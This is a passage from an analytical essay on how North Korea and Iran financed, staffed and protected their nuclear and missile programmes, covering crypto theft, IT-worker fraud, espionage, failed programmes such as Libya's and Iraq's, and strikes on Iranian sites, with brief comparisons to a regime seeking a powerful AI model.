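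38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticizes the monitoring team for collecting many examples of laundering without showing how they fit together into a financial network. It also notes that, by the team's own account, these parent bodies spend money on construction and consumer goods as well as weapons. Better records would only partly help, because stolen money spent on imported food frees other money for missile parts. The official percentages are therefore best treated as informed guesses.

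### IT workers under false names

North Korea also earns money by having its programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies. They apply under stolen or borrowed identities, so an employer may believe it has hired an American in Texas. The company sends a work laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it switched on so that the programmer can control it from China or Pyongyang. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

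In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an indictment, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices, after searches of suspected laptop farms in Texas. The FBI said prosecutors had charged 14 people. Prosecutors allege that two Americans helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). That is around $43,000 per company over several years, so the scheme depends on targeting many companies. It brings in steadier income than hacking exchanges does.

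CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat* cites estimates that IT workers bring in a total of $350 million to $800 million a year. That range looks high compared with the monitoring team's figures. The team counted 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China, by far the largest group abroad, and thought a worker typically earned $3,500 to $10,000 a month. Even 1,500 workers at the top rate would bring in only $180 million a year. The rest would have to come from teams inside North Korea or from unusually high earners, unless the estimates are too high.

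The access these IT workers gain may matter more than their wages. An employee can see a company's internal systems without breaking into them, and the monitoring team links IT workers to several cryptocurrency thefts besides Munchables. The FBI has warned that some threaten to publish company data when their employer discovers them, and that they are looking for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance. A regime that wanted to steal an AI model could also get workers hired at the company that holds it.

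The North Koreans running the scheme have also adapted to enforcement, much as the trading companies in China did. They now pay Americans to appear on camera in interviews, and hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the work for a fraction of the salary. Arrests have made the scheme more expensive, but new helpers cost little to recruit, and the FBI says recruiters look for people in financial trouble.

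### Designs from defence companies

In July 2024 the United States, Britain and South Korea published a joint advisory about Andariel, a hacking group within the Reconnaissance General Bureau. It listed subjects on which the group had sought information, including missiles, radar, submarines, fighter aircraft, satellites, and uranium processing and enrichment. On the same day American prosecutors announced charges against an alleged member. They said the group had extorted money from US hospitals by locking their computers, then used the ransoms to pay for servers it used to spy on defence and technology organisations.

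The victims included two US Air Force bases, NASA's inspector general, and companies in South Korea, Taiwan and China. The hackers took more than 30 gigabytes of unclassified data from one American defence contractor, covering materials used in military aircraft and satellites. Much of it dated from 2010 or earlier, but it could still be useful to a country that has never made the materials. The amount of data taken is a poor guide to what an engineer could do with it.

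South Korean companies may have lost more sensitive documents. In 2017 a South Korean lawmaker said that North Korean hackers had probably broken into Daewoo Shipbuilding the year before and copied some 40,000 documents, about 60 of them classified, including plans for warships and submarines. Nobody has publicly traced any feature of North Korea's nuclear-powered submarine to those files.

North Korean hackers have targeted Russia too. In August 2023 Reuters and the American security company SentinelOne reported that North Koreans had access to the network of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a missile maker near Moscow, from late 2021 until at least May 2022. SentinelOne found out because someone at the missile maker had leaked internal emails about the intrusion, apparently by accident. The researchers identified two compromises, one of an email server and one using a hidden program that gave outsiders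 continuing access. Both resembled earlier North Korean operations. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had copied anything.

Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, told Reuters that he would have looked there for the company's method of sealing liquid fuel inside a missile at the factory, which shortens the preparations before a launch. The company had designed a Soviet ICBM that was fueled this way. The method is difficult because the propellants are corrosive. North Korea had announced in September 2021 that it was adopting the method, so it had probably started the work before the break-in, but the hackers might have helped to solve a problem that came up later. Markus Schiller, the rocket engineer who doubted that North Korea had copied the Scud without help, also doubted the value of stolen plans. He told Reuters that building a missile takes much more than drawings.

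The drones that North Korea displayed in July 2023 show how hard it is to prove that stolen data was used. They closely resembled two American models, the Global Hawk and the Reaper. North Korea could have copied their exteriors from hacked files, but it could also have used freely available photographs. The sensors, software and engines would be much better evidence, but outsiders have not examined them.

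### Iranian espionage

Iran has spied on foreign engineering firms in similar ways. In 2017 US prosecutors made public charges accusing two Iranians of hacking a Vermont company in 2012. The company made export-controlled software for designing projectiles, from bullets to guided artillery shells. Prosecutors said the men had sold the stolen software to Iranian universities and to military and government bodies. A third man had already pleaded guilty. The case is unusually informative because it identifies both the product and the kind of customer, though software for designing shells has only limited use for long-range missiles.

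In 2020 prosecutors charged three more Iranians over a hacking campaign against aerospace and satellite companies from 2015 to 2019, and alleged that the hackers worked for the Revolutionary Guards. Such cases show what Iran's military wanted, but they do not show that stolen files were used to build any Iranian missile or centrifuge, and they are not evidence that Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Iran is also not known to have funded its programmes with thefts on North Korea's scale, and it has had oil to sell even under sanctions.

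### What the dates rule out

By the time of the Bangladesh Bank theft, North Korea had tested four nuclear devices, the first in 2006. Two more tests and the first ICBM flights followed by the end of 2017, when the thefts from exchanges were only beginning. The Bangladesh money could have helped pay for those later tests and flights, but $81 million, less whatever the launderers took, cannot have paid for a programme that was already decades old. Iran also had centrifuge drawings by 1987 and had flown the Shahab-3 by 1998, long before the break-in in Vermont.

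An older theft, A. Q. Khan's copying of centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, contributed to both programmes. But Khan could also offer sample machines, suppliers and his own experience. A hacker may well find a supplier list on a company's network, but can't get machines or experienced people that way.

There is a stronger case that stolen money helped the arsenal grow after 2017, and the best evidence comes from the pandemic. North Korea closed its border in January 2020, and its recorded trade with China fell to about $318 million in 2021. Chainalysis estimated at the time that North Korean hackers stole almost $400 million that year. Even after launderers' fees, this was a large sum for a country with so little legal income, and in 2022 North Korea launched more missiles than in any previous year. It may have built them from parts stockpiled earlier, and since 2023 Russia's payments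 for shells and soldiers may also have funded the arsenal. Without the thefts, though, the government would have had to choose more often between missile parts and other imports.

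## Priority, persistence and know-how

Libya bought centrifuges from the same smuggling network as Iran and North Korea, along with drawings of a nuclear weapon, but it never had a working enrichment plant. Iraq spent heavily for a decade and still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Both had oil money and foreign suppliers, so something else must help explain why North Korea succeeded and Iran came close. The main candidates are the priority rulers gave the work, the time they allowed for it, and the skill of the people who did it.

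### What the programmes cost

Outsiders can only guess what North Korea has spent. In 2022 the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state research body, estimated that nuclear development had cost $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion since the 1970s. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons put the country's spending on nuclear weapons at about $856 million in 2023 alone. The institute's higher figure averages only $32 million a year over 50 years. Some of the gap reflects the growth of the arsenal, but much of it probably comes from the methods. The campaign assumes that a set share of North Korea's military budget goes to nuclear weapons, and that budget is itself an estimate. Tunnels that conscripts dig for almost no pay are also hard to price in dollars.

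Estimates of the military budget are not much more reliable. The US State Department estimated that North Korea spent an average of about 23% of its GDP on its armed forces between 2004 and 2014, or roughly $4 billion a year out of $17 billion. North Korea publishes neither figure, and says only that it spends about 16% of its state budget on defence. Even if the true share were half the American estimate, it would be among the highest in the world.

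The $50 billion estimate that Sariolghalam cites for Iran probably covers much more than enrichment. Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour, in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (2013), put the cost of the Bushehr power station alone at nearly $11 billion. They thought the programme had also cost Iran more than $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. But a government that starts with no experience also has to pay for years of salaries and failed designs.

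*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013) puts the cost of Iraq's programme at about a billion dollars. That is close to the South Korean estimate for North Korea, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain why Iraq failed.

### How long they took

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans dates the start of a nuclear weapons project from the decision to pursue a bomb. He puts North Korea's decision in 1980 and Iran's in 1985, the year Iran began its centrifuge programme. Iran denies that it ever decided to pursue a bomb.

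| Milestone | Year | Years from start |
|---|---|---|
| **North Korea (start: 1980)** | | |
| Yongbyon reactor begins operating | 1986 | 6 |
| First nuclear test | 2006 | 26 |
| First ICBM flights | 2017 | 37 |
| **Iran (start: 1985)** | | |
| First successful centrifuge test | Late 1990s | About 13 |
| First full cascade, of 164 centrifuges | 2006 | 21 |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 2021 | 36 |
| Nuclear weapon | None known | |

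Other starting dates are possible. North Korean scientists began training in the Soviet Union in 1956, 50 years before the first test.

Iran had centrifuge drawings by 1987 but did not test a centrifuge successfully until the late 1990s, according to *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021). Its engineers needed several more years to get a full cascade running, but then improved quickly. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% in two more powerful centrifuge models it had developed itself. It could probably also make most of the parts that UN experts had listed ten years earlier as ones its industry could not produce. Sanctions slowed this work less and less as Iran learned to make its own parts.

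North Korea froze its reactor from 1994 to 2002, and Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment from 2015. But both governments kept the people and much of the equipment they needed to start again.

Persistence isn't enough. Libya tried for 33 years, longer than any other country on Hymans's list, and failed. A ruler's determination is also hard to measure, because analysts who infer it from the result will always find that the successful rulers were determined. The sacrifices a ruler accepts are better evidence. North Korea continued its program through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, while Muammar Gaddafi spent the decade pursuing nuclear weapons and offering to abandon the effort in exchange for better relations with the United States.

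### Tacit knowledge

Engineers can write down a centrifuge's dimensions, but much of what they know about making one work comes from practice. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, and drawings and manuals do not convey it.

Many of Iran's early centrifuges broke apart. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, recounts how Iranian engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the machines with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that unbalanced rotors spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The solution was to wear fabric gloves. Nobody had told the Iranians this, and they lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before they figured it out.

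Even American weapons designers had this problem. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose staff could read everything the original laboratory at Los Alamos had written down. Their first two nuclear tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, blames inexperience, though the laboratory was also testing unfamiliar designs. He adds that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 such designers.

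Foreign blueprints therefore save less time than you might expect. Soviet spies obtained plans of the first American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still took four years to build its own, partly because it had to create a nuclear industry first. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge causes early failures, delays and extra cost, but seldom stops a determined country.

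The most reliable way to transfer a skill is to move a person who has it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union and left in 1956. American intelligence agents found him and eventually persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. His 1960 report on the machine later helped Iraqi engineers, but they had only the report to work from.

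Some tacit knowledge becomes less important over time because manufacturers build it into equipment. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first a laboratory needed one gifted technician to make the method work, but now it can buy a machine and train anyone to use it. How much a new technology depends on experienced people therefore has to be judged case by case. A trained AI model may be more like the DNA-copying machine than a centrifuge blueprint, because much of its makers' skill is already in the weights.

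### Training, rewarding and keeping scientists

Successful nuclear states have mostly used their own citizens, according to Carrigan. They educated scientists at home, sent some of them to foreign laboratories early in the programme, and brought them back to train others. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne, an American national laboratory. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactors. Western governments, meanwhile, were concentrating more on stopping Russian weapons scientists from leaving than on the foreign students arriving.

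North Korea's nuclear programme began the same way, with the training at Dubna. Its missile programme may be an exception, if Schiller is right that Soviet or Russian engineers did much of the early work.

Most of the evidence on how North Korea treats its scientists concerns Kim Jong Un, who took power in late 2011. *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2018), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes how he purged other parts of the elite but spared scientists. He gave them new apartments and better food rations, apparently promoted them on merit, and had a reputation for accepting failed tests as part of learning. Outsiders know this largely from state media and defectors. His treatment of scientists may help explain the rapid progress up to 2017, but not the first two nuclear tests, which took place under his father.

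North Korea also keeps its scientists because its citizens cannot freely leave, which gives it an advantage over more open dictatorships. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered his government to build a bomb after India's 1974 nuclear test, but many of the scientists he needed had already moved to Western Europe.

Iran had to keep a team together after stopping the team's project. The IAEA reported in 2011 that when Iran halted the Amad Plan in late 2003, the staff stayed on to record what they had achieved. The project's head, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, later ran a series of successor organisations, the last of which was SPND, a defence research body. In 2019 the US State Department said that SPND still employed scientists from the old project on research with both civilian and military uses. Iran denied ever having had a weapons project.

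This arrangement kept open Iran's option to build a weapon but did not produce one. But skills fade without practice, and Iran's scientists, unlike North Korea's, are not known to have tested a nuclear device.

### Libya

Under Gaddafi, Libya first tried to buy finished nuclear weapons, reportedly asking China in 1970 and India in 1978, but both refused. It then bought equipment, including a small uranium conversion plant that arrived in portable modules in 1986 and stayed in storage until 1998. A foreign expert, reportedly from a German firm, worked on centrifuges in Libya until 1992 without producing one that ran. These details come from NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, which draws mainly on what Libya later told the IAEA.

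In 1997 the Khan network supplied Libya with 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libya took until October 2000 to run one of them successfully. It planned cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but by 2002 it had finished only the smallest. It had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. In late 2001 or early 2002 it received the network's drawings of an implosion bomb, apparently a Chinese design from the 1960s. Libya told inspectors that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the drawings.

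In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks), Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed people from Libya's programme and used its records, describes the working conditions there. Telephones and photocopiers did not work. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes. Scientists earned little, had to do military service and often stayed away from work. The government could hardly dismiss them because it already had too few. Gaddafi saw universities as a source of opposition and did not want to spend more on teaching science.

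Surveillance of its supplier brought Libya's programme to an end. American and British intelligence agencies had known since 2000 that Khan was selling to Libya, and they followed one consignment from the factory in Malaysia to the *BBC China*, the ship that Western governments stopped in October 2003. Four days after the ship was diverted to an Italian port, American officials showed the Libyans photographs of the centrifuge parts on board. Libya renounced its programme that December.

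The seizure was only one of several reasons Gaddafi gave up. His envoys had offered to discuss his weapons in March, days before the invasion of Iraq, and he badly wanted an end to sanctions. Most of the 10,000 centrifuges had not arrived when he gave up, so nobody knows what Libya would have done with them. But his team had connected only nine machines and was a long way from being able to run thousands.

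### Iraq

Iraq had better scientists and got further. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein told his scientists to choose methods they could master without seeking foreign help, because that might alert other countries. They mainly used calutrons, large magnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned because they were inefficient. In 1985 the scientists promised an unspecified breakthrough by 1990. By 1987 they could see that they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell Saddam. They blamed the delay on another agency, which was run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam then put Kamel in charge of the programme.

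Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what happened next. In Hymans's account, which Hibbs summarises, the project had slowly begun to make progress before Kamel wrecked it. He switched the effort to centrifuges, set impossible deadlines, frightened the staff and exposed the work by buying on the black market. By the end of the Gulf War, the centrifuges had not enriched any uranium. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the reorganisation and the German equipment Kamel bought had started to produce results. She believes Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

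Nobody can know how Iraq's program would have turned out in the 1990s without the invasion. The lack of enriched uranium shows that Iraq still had a lot to do, but Iran's centrifuges had produced very little for almost two decades before they began to work well. An observer in the early 1990s could have judged Iran's program a failure too.

### Rulers who meddle

Hymans tries to explain why nuclear projects have become slower and less successful even though the technology is older and better known. He counts seven projects that began before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's outcome was still open. The rise in failures is clearer than the slowdown, because the three later successes took 5, 18 and 29 years. Without North Korea, which took 29, their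 average would be under 12.

Hymans attributes this to management. Scientists work well when they have enough resources, control how they do their work and care about the result. Rulers who govern through personal loyalty and favours, which Hymans calls neo-patrimonial rule, tend to interfere by appointing relatives, demanding quick results and punishing people who report bad news. States with settled rules and professional civil services restrain their leaders more.

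*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a published discussion of the book, includes several objections. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that Stalin's Soviet Union built its bomb faster than any country except the United States, and that Mao's China also succeeded. Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Iraq also built missiles and chemical weapons under Saddam.

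Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but do not determine outcomes. In China, a capable general, Nie Rongzhen, had protected the scientists from Mao's interference. On Iraq, he argued that Saddam had always had control over his scientists, but that political control became crushing only under Kamel.

North Korea is a harder case. It is one of the clearest examples of personal rule, and Hymans expected it to advance very slowly at best. At first the record supported him. He did not count the weak 2006 test as a success, so by his count North Korea took 29 years to succeed, in 2009. In 2013 Kampani still thought it had largely failed to build reliable warheads or long-range missiles. In 2017 North Korea tested what it called a hydrogen bomb and flew two types of ICBM.

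Hymans could defend his argument by pointing out that Kim Jong Un's treatment of scientists looks like the management Hymans recommends. But if a dictator can simply choose to manage one project well, then knowing that a country is a dictatorship is much less useful for predicting whether it will succeed.

### Weak states

Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on neglect than on interference. In her view, dictators such as Saddam and Gaddafi weakened their own institutions so that nobody could challenge them, which left them unable to plan a complicated project or check its progress. They knew nothing about nuclear science and heard only what their scientists chose to tell them. Her explanation fits Iraq before 1987 better than Hymans's does, and it fits Libya very well.

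She treats North Korea as a strong state, which would explain why it succeeded. It controls its population and officials closely, but it failed to prevent a famine. Calling it strong because it built a bomb would make the argument circular. It is fairer to test the argument on a judgement she made in advance. In the War on the Rocks article, she called Iran a strong state and thought it much more likely than Saudi Arabia to get nuclear weapons. Iran has since enriched uranium to 60%, but it already had far more nuclear infrastructure than Saudi Arabia when she wrote.

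### Centrifuges within most states' reach

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied how twenty countries developed centrifuges and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) instead counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with few people and little technology.

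Governments had secretly reached a similar view decades earlier. In a declassified study published by the National Security Archive, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, an American government contractor, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

Libya looks like a counterexample because it failed despite having money, foreign experts and ready-made machines. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp attributes Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, to political and bureaucratic institutions. A state still has to know how to run a research programme, and he thinks export controls can make weak management worse. Like Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer, Kemp believes that organisation is now a bigger obstacle than physics, but he thinks it will stop only a few states.

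Kemp's sample may make that number look too small, because several of the countries he studied, such as Italy and Sweden, are industrial democracies with good universities. Their success shows that a competent team can build the basic machine, but not how many poor dictatorships could assemble such a team. His conclusion also covers only enrichment, and a state with enough enriched uranium must still build a warhead and a missile.

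### Why new technology has changed little

Alexander Montgomery argued in 2013 that foreign help can slow a nuclear programme. He extended the argument in 2025 in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, which divides the spread of a technology into four stages. People first gain access to the technology, then put it to use, then fit it into their existing systems, and finally other countries react. Access can be easy even if every later stage goes badly. A country may lack tacit knowledge, suitable factories or a steady purpose, and its opponents can respond with export controls and sabotage.

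Montgomery's main example is the Khan network. He thinks it slowed its customers down, though most people regard it as a disaster for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Khan had copied incomplete plans for a centrifuge that its European developers had already abandoned. Its rotor, made of several tubes joined by flexible sections, had to pass through speeds at which it could shake itself apart. By Kemp's estimate, Pakistan took six years to develop the machine, while countries that designed simpler ones for themselves took two on average. Iran and Libya inherited the difficult design. Because the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies also knew what to look for.

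The argument is persuasive about Libya and less so about Iran. The two-year average comes from countries that managed to design a centrifuge, so it doesn't show that Iran could have done so in the 1980s, during its war with Iraq. The purchases may have helped Iran find a design and suppliers sooner, then slowed it down because the design was so hard to build. North Korea chose a better design, the P-2, and was probably making its own parts by 2009. Montgomery points out that North Korea's first bomb used plutonium, so Khan cannot have sped up that test, but accepts that centrifuges have since enlarged the arsenal.

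Montgomery also expects 3D printing, AI and better satellite imagery to have little effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A printer can produce a centrifuge part from a digital file, but the operator needs skill and special metal powders, some of which are already export-controlled. AI might help engineers design parts quickly and help inspectors find the factories. He discusses AI as an aid to making or detecting nuclear weapons, so his conclusion may not apply to a regime that wants a powerful AI model for its own use. The four stages are still a useful checklist for that case.

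### The projects that failed

North Korea and Iran stand out because they got so far, so any estimate of another regime's chances has to include the projects that failed. The table lists all ten projects that Hymans dates to 1970 or later, with a rough reason for each failure.

| Country | Start | Outcome | Years | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Failed | 33 | Little progress, then a deal to end sanctions |
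| South Korea | 1970 | Failed | 8 | American pressure |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded | 18 | |
| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded | 5 | |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Failed | 13 | Too few skilled scientists |
| Brazil | 1978 | Failed | 12 | Less need as security improved |
| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded | 29 | |
| Iraq | 1982 | Failed | 9 | Slow progress, then the Gulf War |
| Iran | 1985 | Open | | |
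| Syria | 2001 | Failed | 6 | Israeli air strike |

Eight of these ten countries, all except South Korea and South Africa, are on Fuhrmann's list of countries that score low on the measure of government capacity Hymans uses. Leaving out Iran, two of the other seven succeeded, or 29%, though one different result would change that rate a lot. Of the two better-governed countries, one succeeded and the other failed. These are too few cases to prove that personal rule causes failure, but enough to show that North Korea is not typical.

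Even this list probably leaves out failures. The Diplomat's *North Korea Goes Nuclear* (2019) recounts how Taiwan began pursuing a bomb three times between the 1960s and the 1980s and gave way to American pressure each time. A secret project that collapsed early may never have become public.

Most of the failures had causes other than incompetence. Taiwan and South Korea stopped because they depended on the United States for protection, which North Korea never did. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) attributes the failures of Iraq and Syria mainly to Israel's willingness to use force. A lack of skill looks like the main obstacle only in Libya and Yugoslavia, though Iraq is disputed. The record of failures therefore makes the engineering look harder than it was. But air strikes and the loss of an ally matter just as much as technical problems when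 estimating a new regime's chances.

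## Protection from attack while the programmes matured

Israeli aircraft ended Syria's nuclear project in 2007, and the Gulf War ended Iraq's in 1991. Neither country had a bomb that might have deterred the attack. Any state building nuclear weapons has to get through a period when its enemies may know about the project but do not yet have to fear a nuclear response. A regime building a large AI data centre would be in the same position if other governments were willing to bomb it.

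The danger adds up over the years. If the chance of an attack in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented risk of 5% a year, that gives:

5 years: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

25 years: 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

The actual risk of attack varies over time, but a slow programme needs more protection than a fast one, and the North Korean and Iranian programmes were both slow.

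### Hiding, hedging and shelter

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang sorts states by how they deal with the danger of being attacked before they have a weapon. Some hide, hoping to finish a weapon before anyone finds out. Others hedge, building the ability to make a bomb while putting off the decision to make one. A third group pursues the bomb under the shelter of a great power that has its own reasons to tolerate the project, as Pakistan did in the 1980s, when the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The fourth strategy is sprinting, an open rush for the bomb that only states that are hard to attack or coerce can risk.

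Hiding a nuclear weapons programme has seldom worked. Iraq, Libya and Syria tried it and failed, though South Africa succeeded. The three states that Narang classifies as sheltered by a protector, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, all built weapons. But three cases are few, and it is easier to judge that a state had a protector after it has survived.

### North Korea and the crisis of 1994

North Korea at first hid the extent of its nuclear programme. In 1992 IAEA inspectors analysed samples from Yongbyon and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused their requests for further inspections. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs.

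In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared a plan to bomb Yongbyon. William Perry, defence secretary at the time, and his former assistant Ashton Carter wrote in the Washington Post in 2002 that they had been confident of destroying the site without spreading radiation. The administration held back because it expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South. Seoul is about 50 km from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and a North Korean negotiator had threatened in March 1994 to turn the city into a "sea of fire". According to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* (1997), commanders told Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months of a war.

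Those figures are for a full-scale war. *North Korean Conventional Artillery* (RAND, 2020) estimates the casualties from artillery alone. In the worst of its five scenarios, an hour of shelling kills or injures more than 200,000 people. The estimate assumes that the gunners aim at civilians rather than at the forces firing back at them, but a president considering a strike could not rule that out.

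The crisis eased in June 1994, when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and Kim Il Sung agreed to freeze the nuclear programme. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea was to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and fuel oil until they were finished. The reactors fell years behind schedule, North Korea began buying centrifuge technology, and the deal collapsed in 2002. By then the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. North Korea expelled the inspectors and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods.

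Six-party talks between North Korea, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and the United States began in 2003. North Korea promised in 2005 to give up its nuclear weapons, tested one the next year, and blew up Yongbyon's cooling tower in 2008 under a later deal. It left the talks in 2009 after a dispute over how to verify its promises. Negotiations both protected the programme and delayed it. Critics say that North Korea used them to gain time, but the 1994 freeze kept the Yongbyon reactor idle for eight years, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors it had been building.

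China's protection is harder to measure. A 1961 treaty commits China to defend North Korea against attack, and it does not want a collapsing neighbour or American troops on its border. But its protection was conditional even in 1994. Oberdorfer reports that in June of that year China privately warned North Korea that it might not block UN sanctions. China later helped North Korea more through trade, which helped keep it solvent, than through diplomacy to prevent an American attack.

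Narang's label therefore fits North Korea only partly. Its artillery and army would have made an attack terrible even without China, and American planners gave them much attention in 1994. Both were legacies of the Korean War and the decades of hostility that followed. A similar regime could copy North Korea's procurement methods, but it could not easily gain the ability to shell a city of ten million people from its own territory.

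### The reactor in Syria

Syria shows what could happen to the same technology without that protection. In the early 2000s it began building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. American officials said North Korea had helped, and in April 2008 they released photographs from inside the building, which closely resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. One photograph showed a manager from North Korea's reactor fuel plant beside the head of Syria's atomic energy commission.

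Syria hid the reactor in a plain square building with no visible air defences, because missile batteries would have attracted attention. This left the site defenceless once Israel found it. Israel asked the United States to bomb the reactor. President Bush declined, partly because American intelligence had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

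Israel said nothing in public about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the rubble and put up another building on the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

No one attacked North Korea, the supplier. It had tested a nuclear bomb eleven months earlier, and the United States continued to negotiate with it. The test alone does not explain the difference, since North Korea could already retaliate with its artillery near Seoul, while Syria had no comparable way to retaliate.

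### Iran under sabotage

Iran hid its centrifuge programme until exiles exposed Natanz in 2002. It then switched to hedging, keeping the option to build a weapon without building one. It halted the Amad Plan, its nuclear weapons project, in 2003 and continued enriching uranium under inspection. Many governments accepted in principle that enrichment could serve civilian purposes, but Iran had neither the secrecy nor the patron that might have protected the programme.

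Iran's enemies first used methods short of bombing. In 2010 a security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, a computer program written to attack industrial controllers. At Natanz it sped up and slowed down the centrifuges until some broke, while showing operators normal readings. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created it. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran's total output of enriched uranium still rose in 2010.

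Attackers also killed four Iranian scientists in Tehran between January 2010 and January 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the Amad Plan, in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel. Such killings remove tacit knowledge and may frighten other scientists away. But by 2010 Iran had been training people for decades and could spread their work among many institutions.

The 2015 nuclear deal protected the programme in a different way, because the longer warning time gave other governments less reason to attack. Iran also stopped enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. No publicly known attack damaged an Iranian nuclear site between the signing of the deal and July 2020, when an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. The United States had left the deal two years earlier. Iran announced it would build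 a replacement for the hall inside the nearby mountains.

Iran also had a deterrent similar to North Korea's guns. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia it armed, had tens of thousands of rockets aimed at Israel, and Iran's own missiles could reach Israeli cities and American bases. In autumn 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed much of its arsenal, then bombed Iran's best air defences. This made an attack on the nuclear sites less risky while Iran still had no bomb.

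### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day campaign against Iran, during which it killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. American bombers joined on 22 June and dropped 14 of the heaviest conventional bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz. According to Murphy, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. They also hit the conversion complex at Isfahan. Iran would need such a plant to turn enriched uranium gas into metal for a weapon.

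President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but in February 2026 he said Iran had restarted it. On 28 February, while the two governments were still negotiating, the United States and Israel attacked again, this time across the country, and killed Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil.

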